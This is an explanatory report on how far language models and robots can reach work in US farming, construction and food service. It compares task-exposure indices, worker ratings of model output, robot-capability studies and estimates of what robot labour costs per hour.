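# How far AI reaches essential jobs: farming, construction, food service and the sectors that use AI every day

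## Essential work and the claim that AI affects every job

Essential work supplies basic needs, such as food, shelter, health care, transport and utilities, and must continue in an emergency. The term entered everyday speech in 2020, when governments closed most workplaces to slow COVID-19 and had to decide who would still go to work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, executives, consultants and writers have often predicted that AI will change every job. Much of their evidence comes from offices. Farming, construction and food service employ more than 20 million people in the United States, mostly in manual work away from a desk, so these sectors are a hard test of the claim that AI will change every job.

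### Who counts as an essential worker

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, set out an international definition of essential workers in its *World Employment and Social Outlook 2023*. It prefers the term "key workers", because in many countries "essential services" is also a legal label that limits the right to strike. The ILO collected the lists of essential activities that 126 countries issued in March and April 2020, and kept the 47 sectors that at least 90 of those countries treated as essential. Within those sectors it identified 40 broad occupations. It removed the 15 that people in most of the world could do from home, because it wanted to study the workers who had to leave home and risk infection. A key worker is someone who holds one of the remaining 25 occupations in one of the 47 sectors.

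By that rule, 52 percent of workers are key workers across the 90 countries with data. The share ranges from 24 percent in Israel to 87 percent in Mozambique and averages 34 percent in high-income countries. Food-systems workers, the ILO's group for farmers, farm labourers, fishers and kitchen assistants, make up about 60 percent of key workers in low-income countries and about 10 percent in high-income ones.

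The ILO's sector list includes farming but not construction or hospitality, because those two fell short of the 90-country threshold. As a result, a kitchen assistant counts as a key worker in a hospital but not in a restaurant, and a bricklayer counts if she works for a water company but not if she works for a builder.

The US government defined essential work much more broadly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published several versions of a list of critical infrastructure workers. Its director issued version 4.1 in *Advisory Memorandum on Ensuring Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers' Ability to Work* (Easterly, 2021). The agency meant the list to be "overly inclusive", and states and employers could add to it or subtract from it. It covers farm and ranch workers, restaurant and take-away staff and construction workers,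 as well as teachers, IT staff and, under food distribution, "blockchain managers".

The list mixes whole industries with single occupations, so to count these workers, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) translated it into standard industry codes. According to the CDC's *About the Essential Worker Code Set*, the coders marked an industry as essential if any part of it matched the list, and they included everyone in that industry whatever their occupation. Using a list of industries from the CDC, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 107.5 million private-sector workers in essential industries in 2019, or 85 percent of private employment, but cautioned that an essential industry is not the same as an essential occupation. A separate count in the LMI Institute's *Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* also came to more than 100 million. The Brookings Institution, a think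 tank, proposed a narrower group of "frontline" workers, people in essential industries who must be physically present at work, which is close to the ILO's idea.

Essential workers will appear to use AI more under the US list than under the ILO's rule, regardless of how much farms and kitchens use it. This is because the US list includes jobs that people can do from home, which the ILO's rule excludes. These are mostly computer jobs, and therefore the ones a chatbot reaches most easily.

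### The size of the three sectors

Construction had 8.37 million payroll jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 5.3 million of those were with specialty trade contractors, firms that do one kind of work such as roofing, plumbing or wiring.

Farm jobs are harder to count because the Bureau's payroll survey excludes farm workers. Its household survey found 1.14 million people in farming, fishing and forestry occupations in October 2026, but that figure omits people who run farms, whom the Bureau classes as managers. The same survey found 87,000 unemployed people who had last worked for wages in agriculture and related industries. Their unemployment rate was 4.7 percent, which implies that about 1.8 million others had such jobs. The 2022 Census of Agriculture counted about 1.9 million farms, so the country has roughly as many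 farms as hired farm workers. Food service is the largest of the three sectors, with about 12 million payroll jobs in restaurants and bars.

Construction pays more than farming and food service. Production and nonsupervisory workers in construction earned an average of $37.83 an hour in November 2025, according to Design and Build with Metal's *Construction Firms Add 28K Jobs in November Outpacing Overall Job Growth* (2025). The sector's hourly earnings were 19.7 percent above the private-sector average in January 2026, according to AGC of America's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment, 2022-2025* (2026). Median pay in May 2024 was about $17 an hour for agricultural workers and about $15 for people who serve food and drink. Low pay in food work is not limited to the United States. In the ILO's data, 47 percent of key employees in food systems are low-paid, compared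 with 29 percent of all key employees.

When the ILO published its findings, UN News (2023) quoted ILO assistant director-general Manuela Tomei, who blamed labour shortages in several countries on people's growing reluctance to do work that society does not properly value or reward. Shortages give employers a reason to buy machines, but low wages give them a reason to wait, because a machine saves less money when it replaces a low-paid worker.

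Most businesses in all three sectors are small. Most farms hire nobody, the average construction establishment has about nine employees, and about nine in ten restaurants have fewer than fifty. A small firm spreads the price of a machine over few workers and rarely has an employee whose job is to choose software.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new machine usually takes over only some of the tasks, the worker keeps the others, and the employer rearranges what is left. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study for the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, gives the spreadsheet as an example. A spreadsheet does in seconds what took an accounting clerk a day before the late 1970s. Clerical jobs that consisted of manual calculation disappeared. Accountants,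 who also did other work, remained, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their numbers to grow faster than average over the next decade.

The usual source for the tasks that make up a job is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US government database that lists the tasks, abilities and working conditions of about 900 occupations. For crop labourers, the tasks include picking by hand, running irrigation equipment and recording pesticide use and yields. A researcher can judge whether a given technology could do or speed up each task, then add up the answers. The total is the job's exposure, or how much of its work the technology could in principle do or speed up. Exposure does not measure whether anyone uses the technology.

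A job's measured exposure to AI depends on whether tasks or time are counted. Suppose a job has ten tasks and a chatbot could do one of them, the record-keeping. The job's exposure is 10 percent by number of tasks, but about 1 percent by time if the record-keeping takes five minutes of an eight-hour day.

The ILO's count of key workers depends partly on which occupations people could do from home. To decide this, its researchers combined expert ratings with work by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who had classified occupations using O*NET descriptions. The ILO researchers treated the American result as an upper limit for poorer countries, reasoning that if Americans cannot do a job from home, people in poorer countries cannot either. AI exposure scores based on O*NET also reflect American jobs, which limits their use in other countries. They have a limitation within the United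 States too, because O*NET has a single description for each occupation. A roofer in a crew of three, who may also write quotes and chase invoices, does a different mix of tasks from a roofer in a firm of three hundred.

### Three technologies under one name

Ramírez and colleagues define automation as the use of technology to do work activities that would otherwise need human effort, and AI as one part of automation. Many public discussions drop this distinction, and three rather different things are called AI.

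A self-service kiosk in a burger restaurant usually has no AI in it. The customer taps items on a screen, and the program follows fixed rules to add up the price, take the payment and send the order to the kitchen. The customer takes over much of the cashier's work.

A weeding robot needs AI to tell weeds from crops. Its cameras photograph the row, a model trained on many images labels each plant as crop or weed, and the machine aims a blade, a laser or a jet of herbicide at the weeds. An engineer could not write this program by hand, because no fixed rule describes what a weed looks like in mud and changing light. The robot also needs wheels, power, a mechanic and a suitable field.

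A chatbot is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. It runs on a language model, a kind of AI that learns from large amounts of text. A site foreman can use a chatbot on a phone to draft a safety notice or translate an instruction for a new hire, but it cannot do physical work such as pouring concrete.

The boundaries between the three technologies aren't fixed. A restaurant can add an AI voice to its kiosk, and a tractor can follow a stored path by satellite signal with no AI at all. But the technologies spread at different speeds and for different reasons. One more person can start using a chatbot at almost no extra cost, while a farmer has to buy, store and repair every weeding robot. Growth in kiosks shows that restaurants will pay for automation, but it is weak evidence about their use of AI. Likewise, chatbot use in a contractor's office is weak evidence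 about the use of robots on building sites.

### Who makes the claim, and a sceptic's answer

In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (In These Times, August 2026), Martin Ford, who has written about automation for many years, expects disruption in "virtually every industry, every profession and every employment sector". He cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could destroy half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Jim Farley, head of the Ford Motor Company, who predicted that it would replace half of all white-collar workers in the US. He also describes Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human labour and points to the roughly $18 trillion a year that US workers earn. Martin Ford argues that technology companies have invested so much that they need customers who will pay to replace staff.

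The incentive explains why firms will try to automate jobs, but it doesn't show that a machine can frame a house at a price a builder would pay. The two forecasts from executives are about office work, and extending them to all human labour depends on Ford's expectation that AI and robotics will keep improving quickly.

Ramírez and colleagues make a milder claim in similar words, writing that AI "affects all workers and all jobs". In their base estimate, automation of all kinds, including AI, could cut the demand for US labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth could add more than 40 million. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent, might need to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They list construction among the growing occupations and expect losses mainly in office support, retail and transport. More than 70 percent of workers could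 face new tasks that take up over 15 percent of their time, but a sizeable minority would not. They note that all these figures come from a model.

The economist Daron Acemoglu gave a well-known sceptical answer in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used one estimate that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of the work in the US economy, and another that firms would find the change worth the money for about 23 percent of that work within ten years. Multiplying the two gives less than 5 percent. AI models have improved enormously since those estimates were made, and the 20 percent is certainly too low now, but multiplying the two shares is still the right method. Ford and McKinsey's researchers both need the second share to be high. In farming, construction and food service, it depends on wages, machine prices and firm size as much as on how capable the AI is.

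### Four claims in one sentence

"AI affects every job" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim that AI affects every job can mean that every worker uses AI. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, because one fruit picker who has never used a chatbot disproves it. The relevant evidence is surveys of workers and records of chatbot use. Surveys of employers measure whether firms use AI, so a building firm whose office drafts bids with a chatbot counts as a user even if none of its roofers has used one. Results also depend on the period a survey covers, because more people have tried AI at least once than have used it in the past two weeks.

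A weaker reading is that every job contains some task AI could do. The evidence for this is O*NET's lists of job tasks and researchers' judgments about each task. The claim is already close to true, since most jobs involve a little recording, reading or messaging. For the same reason, it is not very informative unless we know how large a share of each job AI could do and whether the technology is a language model or a robot.

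Others mean that AI will change the number of jobs or the pay in every occupation. Testing this requires payroll and wage data, and the hard part is estimating what would have happened without AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that in November 2026 construction added 8,000 jobs and leisure and hospitality, which includes restaurants, lost 31,000. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) described employment in every major industry as showing little or no change that month. Monthly changes of this size are mostly noise. The US labour force had also shrunk by about a million people in a year, so a restaurant may have had fewer cooks because it could not find more, rather than because of AI.

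Finally, the sentence can mean that AI affects everyone, including people who never use it, through demand, prices or management. For example, an electrician gets work wiring a data centre, or a scheduling program sets a cook's shifts. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and Ramírez and colleagues expect the AI boom to raise demand for workers in what they call the physical economy. This version is the most plausible for farming, construction and food service, but also the hardest to refute, because almost any change in the economy since 2022 could count in its favour. Good evidence for it has to show how an AI company's spending led to a contractor's orders, or how a piece of software changed a cook's hours.

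## Which job tasks language models could do

Several groups of researchers have estimated how much a language model could help in each occupation, and the press often reports their results as lists of the jobs most and least "exposed" to AI. Construction, farming and food service usually rank near the bottom, but how much a low ranking means depends on how the researchers calculate the scores.

### Scoring tasks by time saved

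Many later studies follow the method of *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For each of more than 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the researchers asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, as it might when translating a notice or summarising a report. It scores 0.5 if the saving would also need software built around the model, such as a program that searches a company's own records. The lower score allows for the cost of building that software. Every other task scores 0. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, and the main calculations give tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of the rest.

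The researchers scored the tasks twice, once with human raters and once with GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. In 34 occupations, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. At least 15 of those are in farming, construction or food service, including short-order cooks, dishwashers, agricultural equipment operators, cement masons, stonemasons and the helpers of roofers, carpenters and plumbers.

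By this strict measure, some jobs contain no tasks that AI could do. A dishwasher might save ten seconds by asking a chatbot about a chemical label, but that saving would be too small to count.

### A cook and a manager

How a researcher adds up the scores matters as much as the scores themselves. This table uses invented tasks, times and scores to compare a restaurant cook and a restaurant manager who each work an eight-hour day.

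| Worker | Task | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Cook orders (core) | 300 | 0 |
| Cook | Wash and cut ingredients (core) | 90 | 0 |
| Cook | Clean the station (core) | 60 | 0 |
| Cook | Work out tomorrow's stock order | 20 | 0.5 |
| Cook | Write allergen notes for a new dish | 10 | 1 |
| Manager | Supervise the dining room (core) | 240 | 0 |
| Manager | Plan shifts (core) | 60 | 0.5 |
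| Manager | Order supplies (core) | 60 | 0.5 |
| Manager | Answer emails and online reviews (core) | 60 | 1 |
| Manager | Write job adverts and training notes | 60 | 1 |

If every task counts equally, the cook's exposure is 1.5 divided by 5, or 30 percent, and the manager's is 60 percent. If core tasks count double, the cook's exposure falls to 19 percent and the manager's to 56 percent. If tasks are weighted by the minutes they take, the cook's exposure is 4 percent and the manager's is 38 percent. The manager is twice as exposed as the cook when tasks count equally and nine times as exposed when they are weighted by time.

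A score of 1 doesn't mean the model does the whole task. Suppose the restaurant buys all the necessary software and it halves the time of every exposed task. The manager would save two hours a day and the cook 15 minutes. The owner of a chain might then give each manager a second restaurant to run, but 15 minutes scattered across a shift would not let the owner employ fewer cooks.

Eloundou and colleagues note that barbers came out with fairly high exposure, which they attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. When they weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, the overall results hardly changed. But O\*NET doesn't record how many minutes a day a barber spends on each task, so nobody can weight the tasks by time from that database alone.

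### Scoring the abilities a job needs

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, used abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET rates each occupation on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. In earlier work, the researchers listed ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and strategy games, and paid people online to rate how closely each application relates to each ability. For the 2023 paper, they used only the ratings for language modelling.

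An occupation's score is a weighted average of those ratings:

exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

Each occupation's score is the average of how closely 52 abilities relate to language modelling. Each ability is weighted by how much of it the occupation requires and how important it is to the occupation. Cooks score lower than managers because they depend heavily on manual dexterity, which has little to do with language, while managers depend more on speaking, listening and reading.

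The published scores run from 1.93 for telemarketers to -1.85 for people who press clothes, with the average occupation near zero. Food service managers score 0.06 and restaurant cooks -0.76. The gap between managers and workers is wider in construction, where managers score 0.64 and labourers -1.41, and in farming, where people who run farms score -0.16 and crop labourers -1.43. Construction managers score closer to software developers than to construction labourers.

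Some of the results are odd. Door-to-door sellers and street vendors rank above lawyers, and hotel concierges rank above computer programmers, although Eloundou and colleagues found programming to be the skill most strongly linked to exposure. The new scores, based only on language modelling, have a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, which gave equal weight to ten applications, including video games. Since dropping nine of the ten applications made almost no difference, the scores probably measure something broad, such as how far a job relies on thinking and talking rather than manual work. They can separate bricklayers from accountants, but they are a weak guide to what a chatbot could do for either.

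### The three sectors compared

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, averaged Felten and colleagues' language scores across 22 broad job families. They rescaled the scores so that zero is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. Construction and extraction came last of the 22 at -1.33. Farming, fishing and forestry scored -0.96, and food preparation and serving scored -0.77. Computing came first at 1.45. (The order is nearly the reverse for the authors' own score of exposure to robots.)

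Food service scores higher than farming and construction because talking with customers is a large part of some of its jobs. In Felten and colleagues' list, restaurant hosts score 0.18, waiters -0.47 and dishwashers -1.56.

These averages describe job families, not industries. Construction managers and restaurant managers, for example, both belong to the management family. The effect is largest in farming, where anyone who runs a farm counts as a manager. The United States has about as many farms as hired farm workers, so the farming average of -0.96 leaves out the managers, who make up roughly half of the people working in the sector and handle the paperwork.

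### Answers that workers would accept

Neither method tests whether a language model can do the work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing language models' output to people who had done the job.

The researchers first had GPT-4 go through 18,786 O\*NET tasks and keep those where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then turned these into short written scenarios that included all the information needed and could be answered in text. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario. Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the scenario was realistic, then rated the answers from 1 (start from scratch) to 9 (better than an average worker), without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or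 more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they initially collected because raters had failed attention checks, rushed or contradicted themselves.

The results so far cover 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. Raters accepted 60 percent of all answers, with a higher share accepted in the three manual sectors than in computing.

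| Job family | Language score | Answers accepted without edits | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | -1.33 | 68.4% | 665 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | -0.96 | 68.0% | 175 |
| Food preparation and serving | -0.77 | 64.8% | 1,275 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1.45 | 55.6% | 5,755 |

The farming figure comes from only 35 scenarios with five answers each, compared with 133 scenarios for construction, so a few stricter raters could have moved the farming figure by several points.

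The most likely reason for the reversal is selection. GPT-4's screen removed most of what builders, farm workers and cooks do, leaving the tasks that suit a language model. It kept nearly all computing tasks, including the hard ones. Computing tasks also take longer, but a tenfold increase in length lowered the acceptance rate by only about seven percentage points.

Sartor and colleagues multiplied the share of tasks that passed the screen by the share of answers that raters accepted, to get the share of all tasks in a job family that models do acceptably without human edits. The result is 12 percent for construction and 52 percent for computing. Dividing these figures by the acceptance rates shows that about 18 percent of construction tasks and about 93 percent of computing tasks passed the screen.

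The 12 percent is an average over models of different ages, and the best models of late 2025 did better, with about 70 percent of their answers accepted on tasks that take a person 90 minutes. Mertens and colleagues project acceptance rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if progress keeps its recent pace, which they consider the fast end of what is likely. If models reached 97 percent in construction, the share of construction tasks they could do would rise from 12 percent to about 17 percent. Better writing could not raise it above 18 percent, because the remaining tasks are the digging, lifting and fixing that the screen removed.

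### The ILO's index and the Bureau's categories

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) presented the ILO's index in *Generative AI and jobs*, published with Poland's National Research Institute. The index uses the international classification of occupations instead of O\*NET's American one. According to Aix-Marseille University, the researchers combined a survey with several rounds of discussion among international experts, then used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the classification. They sorted occupations into six groups: not exposed, minimal exposure, and four levels of rising exposure.

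A quarter of the world's workers are in occupations at one of the four upper exposure levels, and 3.3 percent are at the highest. For the other three-quarters, generative AI has little or no bearing on the tasks in their job descriptions. The exposed share is 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. Farming probably accounts for much of that gap, since far more people in poor countries work in farming and far fewer in offices. According to the ILO's news release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the exposed jobs are likely to change rather than disappear.

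In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the ranking is meant to help people plan careers. It combines five existing sources for 831 occupations. Three estimate what AI could do: an earlier version of Felten and colleagues' scores, those of Eloundou and colleagues, and a third set that applies the Eloundou method with a different AI model. The other two count real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and Microsoft's Copilot and match them to tasks or work activities.

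The Bureau first replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. On Felten and colleagues' 2023 list, for example, a restaurant cook would have a rank of 0.30 and a crop labourer 0.06. The Bureau then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two usage sources, giving each occupation two numbers. A clustering algorithm sorted the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high groups. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, a quarter of the total, are in the top group, including web developers and customer service representatives.

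Because every step after the first uses ranks, the categories only compare jobs with one another. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, no occupation would change category. The Bureau warns that "low" does not mean a job will be unaffected or safe from later technology.

### Old models and AI judges

AI has advanced since all of these scores were produced. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year. Current models can process documents many times that length, search the web and operate other software. The Bureau's three theoretical sources also assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023.

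In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues gave half credit to tasks where a language model would need extra software. Much of that software now exists, so a reasonable rough correction is to give those tasks full credit. Average exposure then rises from 47 percent to 70 percent in occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, and from 4 percent to 7 percent in occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, mostly building trades. The correction changes the order of some office jobs at the top of the ranking and widens the gap between office jobs and building trades.

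Construction may still score too low because the raters had to assume that AI could not read measurements off an image. This assumption affects construction much more than accounting because builders work from drawings all day. An AI system that reads floor plans reliably would help them with estimating and ordering.

Another worry is that AI models did much of the judging. GPT-4 scored tasks for Eloundou and colleagues and chose the tasks for Mertens and colleagues. In the Eloundou study, GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same label to about two tasks in three. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used AI models to score O\*NET tasks with a completely different prompt and found a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou scores. Scores from recent reasoning models agreed with one another even more closely, at above 0.8. This suggests that the wording of the prompt matters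 little, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the models were trained on much the same text and may share the same mistakes.

Sartor and colleagues compared AI ratings with a survey of people and found that the AI ratings were in roughly the right order but at the wrong level. This is a serious problem for the estimates of 12 percent for construction and 52 percent for computing, because the gap between them depends almost entirely on how many tasks passed GPT-4's screening. Construction surely ranks below computing, but stricter or more lenient screening might have put it at 6 percent or 25 percent. The worker ratings can't correct this, because nobody rated the tasks that GPT-4 screened out.

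### Physical work scores zero by design

Eloundou and colleagues told raters to assume they had a laptop and no other physical tools. In one worked example, a factory inspector's task of adjusting, cleaning and repairing equipment scores 0 because more than half of it must be done by hand. Tasks with a lot of face-to-face contact, such as in-person demonstrations, also score 0, which lowers the scores of workers who serve customers. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and left the rest to the hired raters.

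This rule is sensible for a study of language models, but it means that the low scores of roofers and fruit pickers are partly an assumption of the method. Newspaper lists of "AI-proof" jobs tend to leave that out. Measures of other technologies produce different results. After allowing for the other factors in their comparison, Eloundou and colleagues found that their scores tended to be lower in jobs that an older patent-based measure rated as exposed to robots, and in jobs that the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated in a 2017 study as likely targets for computerisation.

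Schaal tried to avoid depending on current technology. His index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and grasping, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess and algebra. He had AI models score each task on four features: how much people differ in their ability to do it, how much unwritten know-how it takes, how much digital data exists to train an AI on it, and how far the human brain's built-in advantages help. Maintenance, agriculture and construction again scored lowest. This suggests why manual work might resist AI for some time, though Schaal's scores are also judgments about tasks rather than tests of machines.

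### The paperwork in manual jobs

The scores in these sectors reflect paperwork, and there is a fair amount of it. A crop labourer records pesticide use, a foreman writes up the day's progress, and a kitchen keeps temperature logs and allergen lists. Mertens and colleagues' raters often saw scenarios that involved substantial work. They estimated that a person would need an average of 12 hours for those in construction, 4.5 hours in farming and 2.4 hours in food service, though a few very long tasks raise these averages.

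Paperwork is unevenly spread across construction jobs. In Felten and colleagues' list, construction supervisors score -0.36, a full point above the labourers they supervise, and the cost estimators who price building jobs score 1.13, about the same as payroll clerks. In a large contractor these are separate people, and a chatbot could save the estimator hours without changing the labourers' work. In a small firm where the roofer writes the quotes, the time saved becomes free time for the owner, which counts of jobs or payroll hours would not record.

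Mertens and colleagues also made the tasks easier than they would be on a building site, because every scenario came with all the necessary facts written out. On a site, the facts are in a notebook, on a delivery slip or in the foreman's memory, and someone has to type or dictate them before a model can use them. This is well worth doing for a quote that runs to several pages, but telling a chatbot what a farmer sprayed on which field takes about as long as writing the two-line record by hand.

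## Which physical tasks robots could do, and at what cost

A language model cannot dig a trench, carry plasterboard upstairs or pick a strawberry, so how much of the work in farming, construction and food service can be automated depends mostly on robots. Two groups of researchers published estimates of this in autumn 2026. One compared what robots do with the abilities that jobs require. The other rated which tasks today's robots can perform and in which settings, then worked out where a robot would cost less than a person.

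### Sixteen capabilities and 52 abilities

Sartor and colleagues studied robots with the method that Felten, Raj and Seamans had applied to language models. They used Google's Gemini model to list 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents. The capabilities include grasping, using tools, moving over ground, sensing touch and working beside people. A second AI model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The researchers collected 20 ratings for each pair, prompting the model to take the viewpoint of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer or a safety inspector. They averaged the 20 ratings and divided by 4 to give each pair a score between 0 and 1.

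Adding up an ability's 16 results gives its robot score, R. Spatial orientation, the sense of where one is in relation to other objects, has the highest at 11.75 out of a possible 16. Manual dexterity scores 7.00 and written expression 0.31. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of the robot scores of its abilities:

exposure = Σ (R × I × L) ÷ Σ (I × L)

As in the language formula, I is importance and L is level, here divided by 5 and 7, the maximum values on their O\*NET scales. Suppose a plasterer's job needed only two abilities, manual dexterity with a combined weight (I × L) of 0.40 and written expression with a weight of 0.05. The plasterer would score (7.00 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.05) ÷ 0.45, or about 6.3. A clerk with the two weights swapped would score about 1.1. The researchers then rescaled the results for all 774 occupations in the same way as the language scores.

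| Job family | Robot score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | -1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | -0.96 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | -0.77 |
| Management | -0.92 | 1.01 |
| Computer and mathematical | -1.11 | 1.45 |

Construction ranks last of the 22 job families for language but first for robots. The rank correlation between the two scores across the families is -0.93, where -1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People who press clothes rank last on Felten and colleagues' language list but fifth of 774 occupations for robots, while telemarketers rank first for language and third from the bottom for robots. Managers, including farmers who run their own farms, rank at the opposite end from the people they employ.

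The near-perfect reversal partly reflects how the scores are built. Both start from the same O\*NET ratings, so a job that depends heavily on the hands has less weight left for speaking and writing. Sartor and colleagues tested how much their list of capabilities added by replacing it with a crude rule that gave 1 to each of the 19 physical and movement abilities and 0 to everything else. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, so the robot score mostly measures how physical a job is.

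Some jobs rank differently than they do under the crude rule. Airline pilots rank 14th for robot exposure, just above crane operators, because flying demands spatial orientation and depth perception. Dancers move down the ranking because stamina and trunk strength have low robot scores.

### Why the robot score is an upper bound

Sartor and colleagues prompted the AI model to assume that the robot already had the capability in question and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. The scores show where robots could matter if the technology delivered everything its developers hope for, so the researchers call them an upper bound. The scores also cover each capability separately. A roofer has to balance on a slope, hold a sheet in the wind and drive a nail all at once, and a robot that could do each of those things alone might still fail to combine them.

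A score of 1.12 shows only that construction jobs rank high on the scale, not what share of the work a robot could do. The ranking seems solid, since a second AI model produced almost the same order of occupations, with a correlation of 0.98. A survey also found the AI ratings in roughly the right order, but it is weaker support because only seven people took part and they rated 50 of the 832 pairs.

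Grouping the same scores by industry avoids the problem of managers being in a separate job family. Out of 250 industries, support services for crop production rank 6th for robot exposure, and highway, street and bridge construction ranks 11th. About 18 percent of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43 percent in industries with high AI exposure.

### Rating tasks by setting

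*What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, defines robots as autonomous machines that sense and act, which excludes the many factory arms that repeat a programmed movement. They had an AI model rate each physical task in O\*NET by whether robots demonstrated today can do it, then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, weighting each task by the working time it takes.

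The ratings run from 0 to 3, depending on how orderly a place the robot needs. A 0 means that no current robot can do the task, even in a highly controlled setting. A 1 means that a robot can do it only in a place designed for it, such as a factory assembly line. A 2 means that a robot can do it in a reasonably tidy workplace, such as a warehouse, and a 3 means that it can do so where conditions are unpredictable, as on a public road. The Korean reporter 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that the study covered about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and that physical tasks make up 46 percent of US working time.

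Robots can do about three-quarters of those physical tasks, which together take up 34 percent of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but nursing and general repair are not, because today's robots can do little of that work even in a controlled room.

The 34 percent includes every task that a robot can do on a line built around it, which matters a great deal for farming and construction. A builder cannot redesign a half-finished house, which changes daily, the way a manufacturer can redesign a factory for its robots. Kitchens are somewhere in between, since the equipment stays in place and the menu changes slowly. Orchards have regular rows, but the weather varies.

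The two studies mostly agree about which jobs are exposed, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 774 occupations. They disagree about jobs such as dentistry, which Sartor and colleagues score high because it needs steady, precise hands, and Anthropic scores near zero because no robot has been shown to be able to do a dentist's work.

### Eighty percent exposed, 0.3 percent cheaper

Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to robots or language models. Robots can reach 34 of those percentage points, and only language models can reach the other 46. If language models do no physical work, the remaining 20 percent consists of about 12 points of physical work that is still too hard for robots and about 8 points of other work, much of which depends on dealing with people.

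The figure counts what a machine can do somewhere, at any price, so it is weak support for the idea that AI will change every job. When Anthropic's researchers included costs, they found that robots were cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. In Acemoglu's terms, the share of feasible work that is worth automating is a little under 1 percent for robots today, compared with the 23 percent he used for AI over ten years.

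### What an hour of robot work costs

Published estimates of the cost of robot labour run from $2 an hour to more than $35. Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes (Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan puts the cost at $10 to $12. Reports from early factory deployments, where robots stand idle for much of the day and need a lot of supervision, put it above $35.

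A robot's hourly cost is its price divided by the productive hours in its life, plus the hourly cost of power, maintenance, software, installation and supervision. A $90,000 industrial robot that lasts five years costs $9 an hour before these other expenses if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $18 if it works 1,000.

Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot called Digit for factories and warehouses, published its cost model in a filing for a planned merger. The company expects its next robot to cost about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That comes to $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. Agility counts the full cost of a worker as $30 an hour, so the robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year, assuming it keeps up with the worker. Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that matching one person currently takes about two humanoids, which would double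 the hours needed.

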